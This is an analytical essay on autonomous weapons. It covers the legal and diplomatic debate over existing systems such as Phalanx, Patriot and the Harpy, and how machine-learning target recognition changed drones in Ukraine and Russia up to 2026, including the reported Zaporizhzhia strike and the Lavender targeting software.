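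In the other categories, Boulanin and Verbruggen found only three models of sentry gun and four operational loitering munitions that could search for and attack targets without an operator. The survey's most useful result is that few machines could search for targets, although machines that select incoming projectiles were in service all over the world.

Most of the counts' limitations suggest an underestimate. The survey left out guided munitions because mapping them would have been a separate study, so none of the 49 is a sensor-fuzed shell, a homing torpedo, a CAPTOR mine or a Brimstone. Roff's dataset covers these better. The survey also omits secret programmes and weapons from countries outside the 12. The counts don't show whether a capability is used. The Super aEgis II, for example, has an unsupervised mode that, according to its maker, no customer uses.

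Boulanin and Verbruggen also called these machines' ability to recognise targets "rather rudimentary". Most could identify only large, distinct military objects such as tanks, aircraft, submarines and radars. Only the sentry guns were designed to recognise people. The software could not assess whether civilians were near a target, which the law of war requires an attacker to consider.

Better sensors had not solved this problem because the difficulty was in the software. Developers needed many images of each target in different weather and against different backgrounds. Such data was scarce for many targets, especially people, and armed forces often kept what they had secret from researchers who could have used it. Machine learning seemed likely to help because engineers would not have to specify how a tank differs from a school bus; the software could learn the differences from examples.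 But engineers could not trace how the software classified an image, or be sure how it would handle images unlike those it was trained on. In 2017, developers still used machine learning for target recognition only in experiments.

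## Old weapons as evidence in the debate, 2013 to 2021

Lawyers, governments and campaigners all cited weapons already in service as evidence, but reached opposite conclusions. Some thought decades of use had proved that autonomous weapons could be lawful and even humane. Others replied that this use had been too narrow to prove anything about new weapons, or that the history of the old ones was a warning.

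### Crootof's argument that the weapons already exist

When campaigners formed Stop Killer Robots in April 2013, supporters and opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons mostly agreed that the weapons did not exist yet. Two opponents, the military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, wrote that none had "even left the drawing board". Crootof (2015) argued in *The Killer Robots Are Here* that both sides were wrong because such weapons already existed.

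Crootof, then a doctoral candidate in law at Yale, defined an autonomous weapon system as one that is "capable of independently selecting and engaging targets", based on information it gathers and limits people program into it. A weapon with this capability is autonomous even if crews never use it. She compared this to a robot vacuum cleaner that can either clean a spot its owner picks or find its own way around the room. The robot can still do the second even if its owner only ever uses it for the first. By the same logic, the SGR-A1 sentry gun is autonomous even if a soldier approves every shot. An ordinary mine is not autonomous, because it only reacts to a trigger, but a mine that calculated whether a child or a tank had set it off would be. Crootof admitted that critics could fairly call this line arbitrary.

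She argues that if armed forces already use some of these weapons lawfully, the whole class cannot be unlawful by nature. The Harpy, for instance, attacks only radars. She also cites Schmitt's point that a weapon unable to tell soldiers from civilians can still be lawful where there are no civilians, as when Iraq fired Scud missiles at troops in the desert in the 1991 Gulf War.

Crootof also compared past weapons bans and identified eight features that seem to help a ban succeed. Only one of them, an active civil society campaign, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Most failed bans covered weapons that were very effective and had no substitute at the time, which is also true of automatic missile defences. A ban would also be hard to police, because outsiders cannot see which mode a weapon is in. She therefore recommended a treaty to regulate autonomous weapons rather than ban them.

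The legal conclusion holds, since one lawful use is enough to refute the claim that no use could be lawful. The evidence that states and the public had accepted autonomous weapons is weaker. Crootof defines these weapons by what they could do, but acceptance depends on how armed forces used them. In several of her examples, including the SGR-A1 and apparently the Guardium, an Israeli patrol vehicle, a person normally approved each attack. C-RAM and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, also need an operator's permission to fire. Crootof treats both as effectively autonomous because the operator has only seconds to respond. That is a fair point about the operator, but people who tolerated Iron Dome were tolerating a system in which someone still gave the order to fire. Without these cases, her list consists mainly of ship guns, a few missiles and drones, and mines that release torpedoes.

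Human Rights Watch and its partners at Harvard had already answered the legal argument in 2014, writing that "narrowly constructed hypothetical cases" of lawful use should not legitimise the weapons or stand in the way of a ban. Crootof replied that the cases were real and that the objection was about policy, not law. She was right on both counts, but the cases were still narrow. The accepted weapons mostly defended a fixed site or a ship, or attacked military objects in places with few civilians. Even Work, who defends the American record, says the US military pursued autonomous weapons "only for rigidly prescribed situations".

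Stop Killer Robots reasoned similarly in 2020, according to Bode and Watts's *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). It said that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to remain under meaningful human control because they work within tight limits, attack munitions rather than people, and let a person override them. A ban that exempted such weapons would avoid much of the resistance Crootof predicted. States had made a similar exemption for some sensor-fuzed munitions in 2008. Crootof also foresaw exemptions, and thought they would win more signatures but fail to stop investment in autonomy. Her argument is therefore strongest against a ban on every weapon her definition covers, but the main campaign was not asking for one.

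### The American working papers

The United States presented the old weapons more positively. It submitted two papers on autonomous weapons before the GGE first met in November 2017, and a third before the next meeting in April 2018. Lawfare describes the American reasoning as based on examples of how earlier autonomy-related technologies had protected civilians. The third, *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*, draws on "existing State practice". It starts from the premise that civilians die even in lawful attacks, so any technology that reduces those deaths serves the purpose of the CCW.

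In a later statement, the United States' *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), American diplomats proposed that the GGE catalogue such benefits and suggested five:

- munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves
- better awareness of where civilians are
- better estimates of what an attack will do
- faster and more accurate attacks, through automated identification, tracking, selection and engagement
- less need to fire immediately in self-defence

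Older weapons provide real examples of several of these humanitarian benefits, such as C-RAM's self-destructing rounds. A base that can stop incoming shells also has less need to fire back at once at a launch site that may be beside houses. Iron Dome probably has the strongest humanitarian claim, because it protects towns. Crootof cites an Israeli report from July 2014 that the system had shot down 90 percent of the rockets it engaged.

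But only the fourth benefit on the list, more accurate attacks, requires a machine to select targets. A self-destruct fuze works equally well on a shell that a person aimed. Better information about civilians helps whoever decides to fire, whether a person or a computer. These examples show that automation can reduce harm, which few critics of autonomous weapons deny.

The evidence on accuracy has a similar gap. Work notes that half the bombs American aircraft dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet (about a kilometre) from the aim point, while guided weapons now miss by tens of feet or less. If the typical miss shrinks to 33 feet, the area of the circle that contains half the bombs becomes 10,000 times smaller, which makes people living near a target much safer. In most cases, though, a person chose the aim point and the machine only steered towards it, so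 better steering would not prevent an attack on the wrong building.

Work's claim that "eight decades of combat experience" support autonomous functions has the same problem. He counts from May 1943, when the US Navy first used Fido, a torpedo that homed on the sound of submarines. But by the Pentagon's own definitions Fido was semi-autonomous, as were most of the guided weapons that followed. Of the weapons Work classes as autonomous, TASM never saw combat and LOCAAS never entered service. The combat experience with autonomous weapons therefore comes mainly from the air defences of the 1980s, whose record includes Patriot shooting down two friendly jets in 2003.

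Sensor-fuzed munitions fit the American claim better because their submunitions select among vehicles, but the comparison is with bomblets that detect nothing, not with people. An analysis of the war in Afghanistan that Work cites comes closer to a comparison with people. It attributed about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused to mistaken identification, and people made most of the mistakes. This shows a lot of room for improvement, but not that machines would have done better, because people were also making most of the identifications.

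The general claim is therefore only partly supported. This matters because American officials were defending more than homing and better information. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) includes, among the uses of autonomy, engaging specific targets that the operator "did not know of" when activating the weapon, and a good record with guided bombs is poor evidence about that use.

American diplomats also argued that existing law was enough. The United States (2019) called the law of war "a comprehensive framework" for autonomy in weapons, and considered each state's own legal reviews and testing essential to applying it. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) had explained that this might work because commanders can carry out lawful plans with weapons that reliably do what the commanders intend.

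That reasoning holds only if commanders intend to obey the law, and the Saudi-led coalition's use of the CBU-105 in Yemen gives reason to doubt that they do. An American official could fairly answer that the problem was disobedience, which a new treaty would not fix. But there is some evidence that a specific treaty can succeed where general rules fail. The United Arab Emirates has not joined the cluster munitions convention but cited it as the reason for not using its CBU-105s, though this is the government's own account of its conduct. A flat prohibition is also easier to follow, and easier for others to check, than a duty to weigh military advantage against civilian harm.

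At the April 2018 meeting, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States explicitly rejected any move to negotiate new law, and about two dozen other states, mostly European, saw no need for it at the time, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018). Support for new law was growing among other governments, and by September 2020 more than 65 parties to the CCW had endorsed group statements calling for a binding treaty, according to Bode and Huelss (2022) in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*.

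### The claim that the weapons did not yet exist

Campaigners described autonomous weapons as new. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) reported predictions that fully autonomous weapons could be developed within 20 to 30 years. In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers said in an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute that they expected autonomous weapons within years rather than decades. They called these weapons the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms, and gave the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet set criteria and kills them. A later warning from robotics companies, quoted in Lawfare, began with the words "once developed", which implied that the weapons did not yet exist.

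Taken literally, the claim was false, because Human Rights Watch and the open letter described autonomous weapons as ones that select and engage targets without human intervention, and the Harpy had done that since before 2000. Human Rights Watch avoided this problem by calling the existing weapons "automatic". It took the distinction from Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and campaigner, who calls a robot automatic if it follows a programmed sequence in a structured environment, and autonomous if it works in an open one.

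Crootof objected that nobody can say what counts as a structured environment in a war. Under Sharkey's distinction, the same gun would be automatic in one place and autonomous in another, so a state could not tell from the gun itself whether a ban covered it. The distinction therefore fails as a way to classify weapons, but it works much better as a way to describe danger, because a gun that fires at any fast incoming object is safer on an empty sea than beside an airport.

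The Red Cross also began by describing future machines. In 2013 Kathleen Lawand of the ICRC described a truly autonomous weapon as a mobile system with some form of artificial intelligence, able to operate in a changing environment with no human control. By 2016 the ICRC was using its much broader definition, although no new weapon had made the change necessary.

There was also a factual argument, which was stronger than the one about definitions. In 2015 no armed force was publicly known to use a weapon that searched for people among civilians and attacked them without an operator's approval. The Harpy searched for radars, and sentry guns detected people but stayed in one place and normally waited for an operator. The quadcopter in the open letter would have searched as the Harpy did and targeted people as sentry guns did, and many more groups could have afforded it. The letter asked for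 a ban only on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, so the existence of Phalanx, a defensive weapon, did not refute it.

The "third revolution" was a forecast of what would happen once such weapons became cheap and numerous. Experience with older weapons could neither confirm nor refute it, because Phalanx protects a single ship and only a handful of countries had bought the Harpy.

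Campaigners weakened their own position by insisting that the weapons lay in the future, because governments could say the same thing. In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, a submission to the British Parliament, Enemark makes this point about Britain, whose strict definition seems to cover only future systems. Bode and Huelss complain that some government experts doubted whether "fully" autonomous weapons would ever exist, and so avoided discussing the functions that armed forces were already automating one at a time.

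The word "fully" in "fully autonomous weapons" still causes problems. *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, a collection published in 2025, calls weapons completely beyond human control largely "a conceptual possibility". That is probably right, but this definition is so strict that hardly any weapon could meet it. Even with the Harpy, the crew decides where it will search and which radars it may attack.

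### Bode and Watts on air defence

The international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts thought campaigners and governments were both neglecting the best evidence available. In a 2021 study, they argued that air defence had already changed what role armed forces consider acceptable for a person in an attack.

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states had operated. Eleven defend a ship or base at short range, eleven protect a wider area, and six intercept ballistic missiles. The information came from manufacturers, defence ministries, think tanks and the press. For each system, they described the automated functions and how upgrades had changed them. Where they could, they recorded two rough indicators of how much control a person could have: the time from detection to firing in automatic mode, and the number of targets the system could handle at once.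 They then studied accidents involving four of the systems, including the Aegis and Patriot cases and the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020.

Five of the short-range systems reportedly respond in about six seconds. Russia's S-400, which covers a much wider area, takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. If 36 targets arrived together, an operator with ten seconds would have less than a third of a second to consider each. Bode and Watts argue that in such conditions it makes little difference whether the operator must approve a shot or may only veto it.

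They call this control "meaningless" in two senses. Operators cannot deliberate about a particular attack, and the phrase "human control" has come to mean less and less over the decades. They think the result is a norm, a shared understanding of what is appropriate, that nobody negotiated and that grew out of buying, upgrading and operating the systems. This norm could undermine a treaty that requires meaningful human control if governments assume their current practice already qualifies.

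One of their examples shows how this can happen even when a rule exists. They report that since 1987 US law has allowed ballistic missile defences to use lethal fire only by "affirmative human decision" at an appropriate level of authority. The law does not define the phrase. Hawley, the Army psychologist who studied Patriot, similarly said that in practice little more than "a warm body" at the controls could meet the requirement. A British defence minister assured the House of Lords in 2014 that even with Phalanx a person must authorise the release of weapons, but in automatic mode that can only mean the decision to switch the mode on.

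Bode and Watts make a good case that operators often have very little control, but their evidence that automation caused the accidents is mixed. They conclude that the crew who shot down Flight 752 were probably operating in manual mode, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile for the computer to have mistaken one for the other. People also decided to fire on the Iranian airliner in 1988. Bode and Watts reply that complicated systems leave operators unable to understand what they are seeing. That may well be true, though crews can also misread simple equipment.

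Because the study selected accidents, it also cannot show how often supervision works, since a crew that notices a mistake and holds fire rarely makes the news. A catalogue of capabilities cannot show how crews use them either. Bode and Watts acknowledge that rules of engagement are mostly secret and that many automatic functions may go unused. One upgrade in their own catalogue, an infrared camera for the French Crotale system, gave operators more information by letting them see whether a dot on the radar is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone.

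The most serious objection is that armed forces tightened their procedures after accidents, which they would probably not have done if they thought thin control was good enough. The 1988 shootdown led to seven years of research and a redesign of the Aegis displays. After the 2003 shootdowns, Patriot crews needed specific permission from the Air Force to fire, and according to Bode and Watts they still did in 2021. Bode and Watts accept the "tactical changes" but say that nobody reconsidered the basic division of work between people and computers. The Army also did not carry out its follow-up training tests for Patriot as planned.

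Both sides have a point. The Air Force's order restored a human decision even at the risk of letting missiles through, which is hard to reconcile with a settled norm of minimal human control. The US Navy routinely kept its automatic modes switched off for months, which also suggests that there was no single norm. But armed forces kept the automatic modes after every accident, and later upgrades often made them faster. Bode and Watts have shown that a person's presence in the procedure is poor evidence that the person controls the attack, but not that armed forces in general had stopped caring about the difference between presence and control.

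### What a precedent can prove

Existing weapons are evidence of what is possible and what states are willing to do. Phalanx proves that a machine can carry out a whole engagement sequence against a missile, however autonomy is defined. When dozens of navies install automatic guns, a treaty prohibiting them is unlikely to attract many signatures, as Crootof said.

That practice may not make the weapons lawful. Customary international law requires "a general practice accepted as law", and Bode and Huelss argue that the everyday use of a weapon usually falls short of this. A navy may use Phalanx because it works, without taking a position on whether machines may choose targets in general. Other governments may stay silent because the gun fires at missiles, or because they also own one.

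Schmitt's Scud example also limits the legal precedent. If a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets is lawful only where there are no civilians, its lawfulness depends on where it is used. Iraq's use of Scuds in the desert did not justify firing them at Israeli cities in the same war.

A safety record is just as hard to transfer. Crootof cites reports that C-RAM had intercepted more than 100 rockets, which shows that the gun can hit rockets but not how likely it is to fire on a friendly helicopter. That likelihood depends on how many helicopters fly past while the gun is active and on what the operator does about them. The same gun could therefore be more dangerous at a busier airfield.

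The failures of older weapons are better evidence about newer ones than their successes are. Some failures are specific to one machine, such as the clock error in Patriot's computer in 1991. But with almost any weapon that selects its own targets, operators can accept a wrong classification, and rare errors can add up when a computer examines thousands of harmless objects. If these problems arise under favourable conditions, they will probably be worse under difficult ones. Patriot's crews misidentified friendly jets even though aircraft had transponders and published routes, which people in a city street do not have.

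## What machine learning has changed, 2020 to 2026

Most older weapons recognise a target by one or two measurements, such as the pulse pattern of a radar, the speed of a missile or the heat of an engine. Engineers chose these measurements because few harmless objects share them. Machine learning for target recognition was still experimental in 2017, but by 2026 Ukrainian and Russian drones carried small computers that could recognise vehicles, and reportedly propane tanks, in ordinary camera pictures.

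A cheap weapon can therefore search for many more kinds of object than before, but its target profile is harder to inspect because nobody writes it as an explicit rule.

### One parked truck, three ways to recognise it

A heat-detecting seeker, like the one in the first CBU-97 discs, will probably miss an army truck parked beside a road once its engine has cooled. If the engine is still warm, the seeker may detect the truck, but it may also detect a warm tractor.

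A designer who wants to find cold trucks can store their shape instead. In template matching, the computer lays a stored picture of the target over each part of the sensor's picture and calculates how well the two agree. A common measure is the correlation coefficient:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²]

Here xᵢ is the brightness of the sensor's picture at point i, tᵢ is the brightness of the template at the same point, and x̄ and t̄ are their averages. A perfect match gives 1, and unrelated pictures give a value near 0. The computer treats the object as a truck if r is above a threshold engineers have set.

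A truck looks different from every direction. If engineers store a view for every 10 degrees of heading, from five heights and at five distances, they need 36 × 5 × 5 = 900 templates for one model of truck in one kind of light. A long shadow or a few branches on the bonnet can still push r below the threshold. Designers of older weapons avoided some of this problem by using sensors whose readings vary less with the light, such as Brimstone's radar or the laser on LOCAAS.

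With a learned classifier, engineers supply examples instead of a template. They collect thousands of pictures, label the ones that contain a truck, and feed them to a neural network, a program that turns the brightness of each pixel into a score through many layers of arithmetic. The network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, which start out random, so the first scores are useless. A training program then measures how far the scores are from the labels and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error:

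new weight = old weight − η × ∂L/∂w

L is the size of the error, ∂L/∂w is how much L changes when that weight changes, and η is a small number that sets the step size. After many rounds, the early layers usually respond to edges and the later ones to combinations of edges, such as wheels under a box. The network learns to detect wheels without an engineer writing a rule for them, because detecting wheels helps to get the labels right.

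A well-trained network can recognise a truck even when its engine is cold, it is partly covered, and the viewing angle matches none of the training pictures exactly. People still choose the categories, collect the pictures and set the score at which the weapon may attack, so Moyes's idea of a target profile still applies. But the profile now consists of thousands or millions of weights, which no officer can read the way a sailor can read a rule such as "500 knots or more".

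| | Heat seeker | Shape template | Learned classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What engineers supply | Limits on heat | Stored views of the truck | Labelled pictures |
| Truck with a cold engine | Probably misses it | Finds it if a stored view fits | Finds it if the training pictures were similar enough |
| Truck under branches | Finds it if enough heat gets through | Often misses it | Sometimes finds it |
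| Typical mistake | A tractor with a warm engine | A civilian lorry of the same shape | A lorry that shares some incidental feature with the training pictures |
| Main way to test it | Work out what falls within the limits, then hold field trials | The same, for each stored view | Run it on many new pictures and count the errors |

The typical danger of learned recognition is that the network relies on incidental features of its training pictures. If most of the army trucks in those pictures stood on mud and most of the civilian lorries on asphalt, the network may partly have learned to recognise mud. A farmer's lorry on a wet track would then get a high score as an army truck. A classifier can also do well on average but badly on one group. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* notes that facial recognition is worse at distinguishing women and young adults, which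 would matter a great deal if a weapon had to tell civilians from fighters.

None of the three methods can establish who is using the truck. If an army and a bakery own the same model of truck, a perfect classifier will give both the same score unless they differ visibly, such as by a painted marking. A truck's legal status can also change from one day to the next while its appearance stays the same.

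### Testing a rule that nobody wrote

Engineers who know a rule can check it for mistakes before anyone uses the weapon. Someone who read Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles in 2003 could have noticed that a descending jet met them. A learned classifier has no such list of criteria, so engineers have to estimate its reliability from samples.

A small test cannot show that a classifier's error rate is very low. If a classifier makes no mistakes on n independent test pictures, engineers can be about 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is roughly 0.05. A perfect score on 3,000 pictures of civilian vehicles therefore supports an error rate below 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were just under that limit, a drone that examined 1,600 civilian vehicles, as in the LOCAAS example, could still be expected to mistake one or two of them for targets.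 Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 pictures without a mistake.

The calculation also assumes that the test pictures are a fair sample of what the weapon will encounter. In a war they usually aren't, because the enemy has good reason to paint vehicles, cover them and build decoys in ways the engineers have not photographed.

A network with fixed weights gives the same picture the same score every time, so it is as repeatable as the if-then code in Aegis, and calling learned systems random exaggerates the difference. Older weapons needed field trials too, because engineers knew the rule but not everything that would satisfy it. The designers of Phalanx knew every condition in its threat test, but the gun still fired at a cloud of chaff. Unlike these older weapons, learned recognition has no written rule that engineers can read to find errors.

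### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor drone with an explosive charge, made by the Turkish company STM. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported on the 2020 fighting in Libya, when forces loyal to the government in Tripoli pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The panel classed the Kargu-2 as a lethal autonomous weapon and said such weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. Many newspapers took this to mean that a machine had attacked people on its own for the first time.

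That goes further than the evidence. The panel described what the weapons could do, but did not establish which mode a Kargu-2 was in during any attack or say outright that one had killed anyone. A person may also have chosen the target of a weapon that attacks without a data link, since a pilot can lock a missile on to a target and leave it to finish the flight alone. Undark calls Libya only the first potential use of a fully autonomous modern weapon, and adds that it is difficult to prove that no human was involved at some point.

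STM's chief executive later said that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. STM had good reason to make this denial, as Samsung did with its statement about its sentry gun, and outsiders had no way to check it.

The same difficulty will arise with other weapons of this kind. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that a drone with little or no data link may leave no operator's log or video of the attack. Attacks that depend more on the machine may therefore leave less evidence of how they happened.

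### The last 500 metres in Ukraine

Better evidence comes from Ukraine, where jamming gave both armies a reason to automate. A pilot steers a small attack drone by watching video from its camera. If a jammer breaks the link just before impact, the drone usually misses. Ukrainian companies have adopted a limited remedy in which the drone carries on towards the target the pilot has already chosen.

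NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of one such drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, in a field outside Kyiv. The Fourth Law, a company run by computer scientist Yaroslav Azhnyuk, makes the drone. The pilot flew it with a control stick and picked out an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. A red flash on the monitor showed the drone had locked on to the car. The pilot then let go of the stick, and the drone flew the rest of the way by itself.

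The drone's onboard computer can take over for the last 500 metres. It runs a neural network that uses hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, light armour, tanks and flying objects. Dozens of Ukrainian units use the drone, according to NPR. The company's head of testing said people always select the target.

Under the US definition, this drone is a semi-autonomous weapon. The work is divided between operator and weapon as it was with the Wren torpedo, but the drone tracks its target by image instead of propeller noise, so it can chase one ordinary car.

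How reliably the pilot can choose a target depends on what the pilot can see when locking on. If the camera covers 90 degrees with 1,000 pixels across, a truck 7 metres long would be about 7 pixels wide in the middle of the picture at 500 metres, and 35 pixels wide at 100 metres. A camera with a narrower view would show more detail, but with any camera, locking on earlier means choosing from a poorer image. At 100 kilometres per hour the drone takes 18 seconds to fly 500 metres, and if the enemy is jamming the link, the pilot cannot call it back during that time.

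Armies have used this kind of guidance widely. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, says that until the summer of 2026 machine vision had been used on a large scale only to finish attacks on targets an operator had chosen. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, writes that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, but considers a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them plausible within a few years.

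Little technical work may separate the two. Azhnyuk told NPR that the same kind of image recognition can let a drone both fly towards a target and choose one by itself. The Bumblebee drone, from former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, may already be more autonomous than the TFL-1. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), its software can pick a particular target from a database, lock on and guide the drone to it, with or without a pilot and despite jamming.

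Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) describes drones that find, follow and destroy targets by themselves, but it also reports Ukrainian soldiers saying that people still decide whether to attack. Both statements can be true if the soldiers mean the decision to send a drone into an area. Sari found the same ambiguity in the word "selection".

### The reported test at Chasiv Yar

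A report published on 10 June 2026 claimed that around mid-2024, near the town of Chasiv Yar, Ukrainian forces switched ten drones to a "Terminator mode", in which the drones cut their communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers. According to Small Wars Journal, the claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. A developer has a commercial interest in making such drones sound capable, so the claim is weak evidence until a second witness or a recording supports it.

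The government's silence is weak evidence against the claim, though. Small Wars Journal says that Ukraine officially has no weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, and that it forbids using AI in the final stage of an interception. If the ban covers attack drones, it is hard to reconcile with dozens of units using the TFL-1, which is designed to fly that final stage. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has said that Ukraine is testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

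### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

The best-documented case is that of a Russian Molniya drone that exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Meduza describes how investigators think such drones work. An operator programs the drone to fly to a particular site, such as a petrol station. Stored pictures of the terrain can help it stay on course. As it approaches, its software searches for a type of object it was trained to recognise, such as a propane tank, and steers the drone towards it.

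The investigators had several reasons for thinking that no person chose the final target:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- The one that killed three people was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting.
- Wreckage contained Jetson Orin computers, a product of the US chip company Nvidia.
- The data on one computer was unencrypted, and officials said its code showed which kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack.

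A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable also needs no antenna, but investigators would expect to find the cable or its spool. A drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need an antenna or a list of objects. Together, the camera, the computer and the code make it most likely that software selected the targets.

Some doubt remains because all this evidence came from one side in the war. The New York Times published photographs of computers from two other drones, not of the wreckage from the fatal one. The conclusion about the fatal drone therefore depends on the word of Ukrainian officials and on the drones in the attack being similar.

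The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone never reached its target because it failed to get round a building near the petrol station. The failure was therefore in navigation, and nothing suggests that the software mistook a person for a tank. If everything had worked, the drone would have blown up propane at a petrol station in a city.

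Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has caused without a human in the loop. That claim is too broad, because Russian forces have laid many mines in Ukraine, and no human is in the loop when a person steps on one.

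"Fully autonomous" also overstates what the drone did. A Harpy's crew chooses a region and some types of radar, whereas this drone's operator apparently chose a single petrol station. On a broad reading of the US directive, the tanks there could count as a specific target group, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. A human made the decision that put the most civilians in danger, which was to attack that site at all.

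A drone with a computer worth a few hundred dollars could look for an everyday object by its appearance, which seems new. Nvidia denies selling the computers in Russia, but says they are widely available from resellers and that it cannot track each one. Ukrainian intelligence found another of the computers in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M, with markings that dated it to March 2025.

### Differences of kind and of degree

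| | Older weapons | Drones with learned recognition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Mostly military equipment with a distinctive signal; people, for mines and sentry guns | Anything that people can photograph and label | Kind, for recognition by appearance; people were targets before |
| Place and length of search | Seconds for a CBU-97, two and a half hours for a Harpy | Usually the end of a flight, or one chosen site | Degree, and some older weapons searched for longer |
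| Civilians nearby | Usually few, though many in Yemen | Many, in the reported attack on Zaporizhzhia | Degree |
| Predictability | Engineers can read the rule | Engineers must infer the rule from tests | Kind |
| Cost and numbers | About $4.4 million for each TASM | A few hundred dollars for the computer | Degree, but very large |
| Changing the target | A new library of radars for a Harpy | New training pictures and an update | Degree |

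Sari expects machine learning to spread autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and places. The Harpy was acceptable without an operator because its targets emitted an unusual signal. Learned recognition lets a drone identify targets without such a signal, such as trucks, but a truck is still as likely to be civilian as before.

The philosopher Erich Riesen thinks autonomous drones could benefit civilians. He told Undark that a frightened soldier may shoot first, whereas an army can program a drone to hold its fire when in doubt, since losing the drone costs only money. The crew of Vincennes, for example, fired on an airliner when they thought their own ship was in danger. But armies would have to choose the cautious setting, and Russia's reported choice of a petrol station as a target gives little reason to expect that they all will. A higher threshold for firing would not have helped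 there, since the station's tanks were the intended target.

The fall in cost may matter more than any change in the software. The 1981 price of one TASM would now buy about 11,000 computers at $400 each, even before adjusting for inflation. An army with thousands of cheap drones can afford to waste most of them, so it has less reason to wait for someone to find a target before launching them.

Using many drones with the same software also makes it possible for them to fail together. Zachary Kallenborn, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Undark that if one drone in a swarm is prone to a certain mistake, the other 999 could be too. Suppose each of 1,000 drones has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking the wrong thing on a given day. If their errors are independent, there will usually be no more than two mistakes a day. If they all run the same network and it misidentifies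 targets in a certain kind of light, there may be no mistakes on most days and hundreds on a bad one. The average is the same, but supervisors used to days without mistakes will be badly prepared for the bad day. Identical mines also share their flaws, but a learned classifier's flaws are harder to find in advance.

Crews have long been able to change a weapon's targets through software. A Harpy's crew could give it a different set of radars to attack, and officers on Aegis ships switched doctrine statements on and off. But they were choosing among signals of the same general type. With a camera and a learned classifier, an update could turn a drone that hunts tanks into one that hunts people. Adam Robertson, whose company Fortem makes a drone that catches other drones in a net, told Undark that switching its software from avoiding aircraft to chasing them was almost as simple as changing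 a plus sign to a minus.

Most military rules are badly suited to weapons that change through software updates. Small Wars Journal notes that armed forces are used to writing rules for a piece of hardware, buying it and maintaining it, not to an update a week later that greatly expands what it can do. The US directive addresses part of the problem by requiring that a weapon be retested after machine learning changes it. That does not help a foreign inspector, who could examine a drone without knowing what software its owners will load later that day.

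Many buyers still want a person to approve each attack. Robertson said all of Fortem's customers did, "without exception", even though the drone only catches other drones. DODAAM's customers wanted the same for its sentry gun. But better recognition, cheap drones and heavy jamming weaken the reasons armed forces had for holding back from weapons like TASM and LOCAAS. This probably explains why these weapons have emerged sooner in the war in Ukraine than they did in peacetime programmes.

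### Software that recommends targets

Much of the machine learning in recent wars is in decision-support software rather than in weapons themselves. This software sorts intelligence and recommends targets, and a person then decides whether to attack. Israeli forces in Gaza have reportedly used one such system, Lavender, to pick out people as targets from patterns in their behaviour. Undark cites an investigation by the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, which found that Lavender worked with "little human oversight". Israel's military denied that it uses AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

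Software has also helped with targeting in the 2026 war with Iran, according to Small Wars Journal. The journal adds that in current US practice AI may help to detect, identify or rank targets, while a person keeps the authority to engage. Patriot worked in roughly this way in semi-automatic mode, but its crew could switch the same computer to automatic, so whether a person makes the decision to engage can depend on a setting.

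Sari nevertheless considers the boundary important. An autonomous weapon applies force directly, so the law on weapons applies to it, whereas decision-support software only informs someone else's decision. Software at a headquarters can also draw on far more data than a drone carries, while the drone mostly matches objects to a profile.

That division of work can also support the opposite view, that the line matters less than it seems. A drone that looks for tanks finds members of a category that people have defined. A system like Lavender, if the reports are right, helps to determine who belongs in the category, which is arguably the more serious judgement. A person's approval also adds little if there is no time to check. The +972 investigation reported that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that it belonged to a man. Hawley described a badly prepared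 Patriot crew as "a de facto fully automated system", and that description would fit such an officer too.

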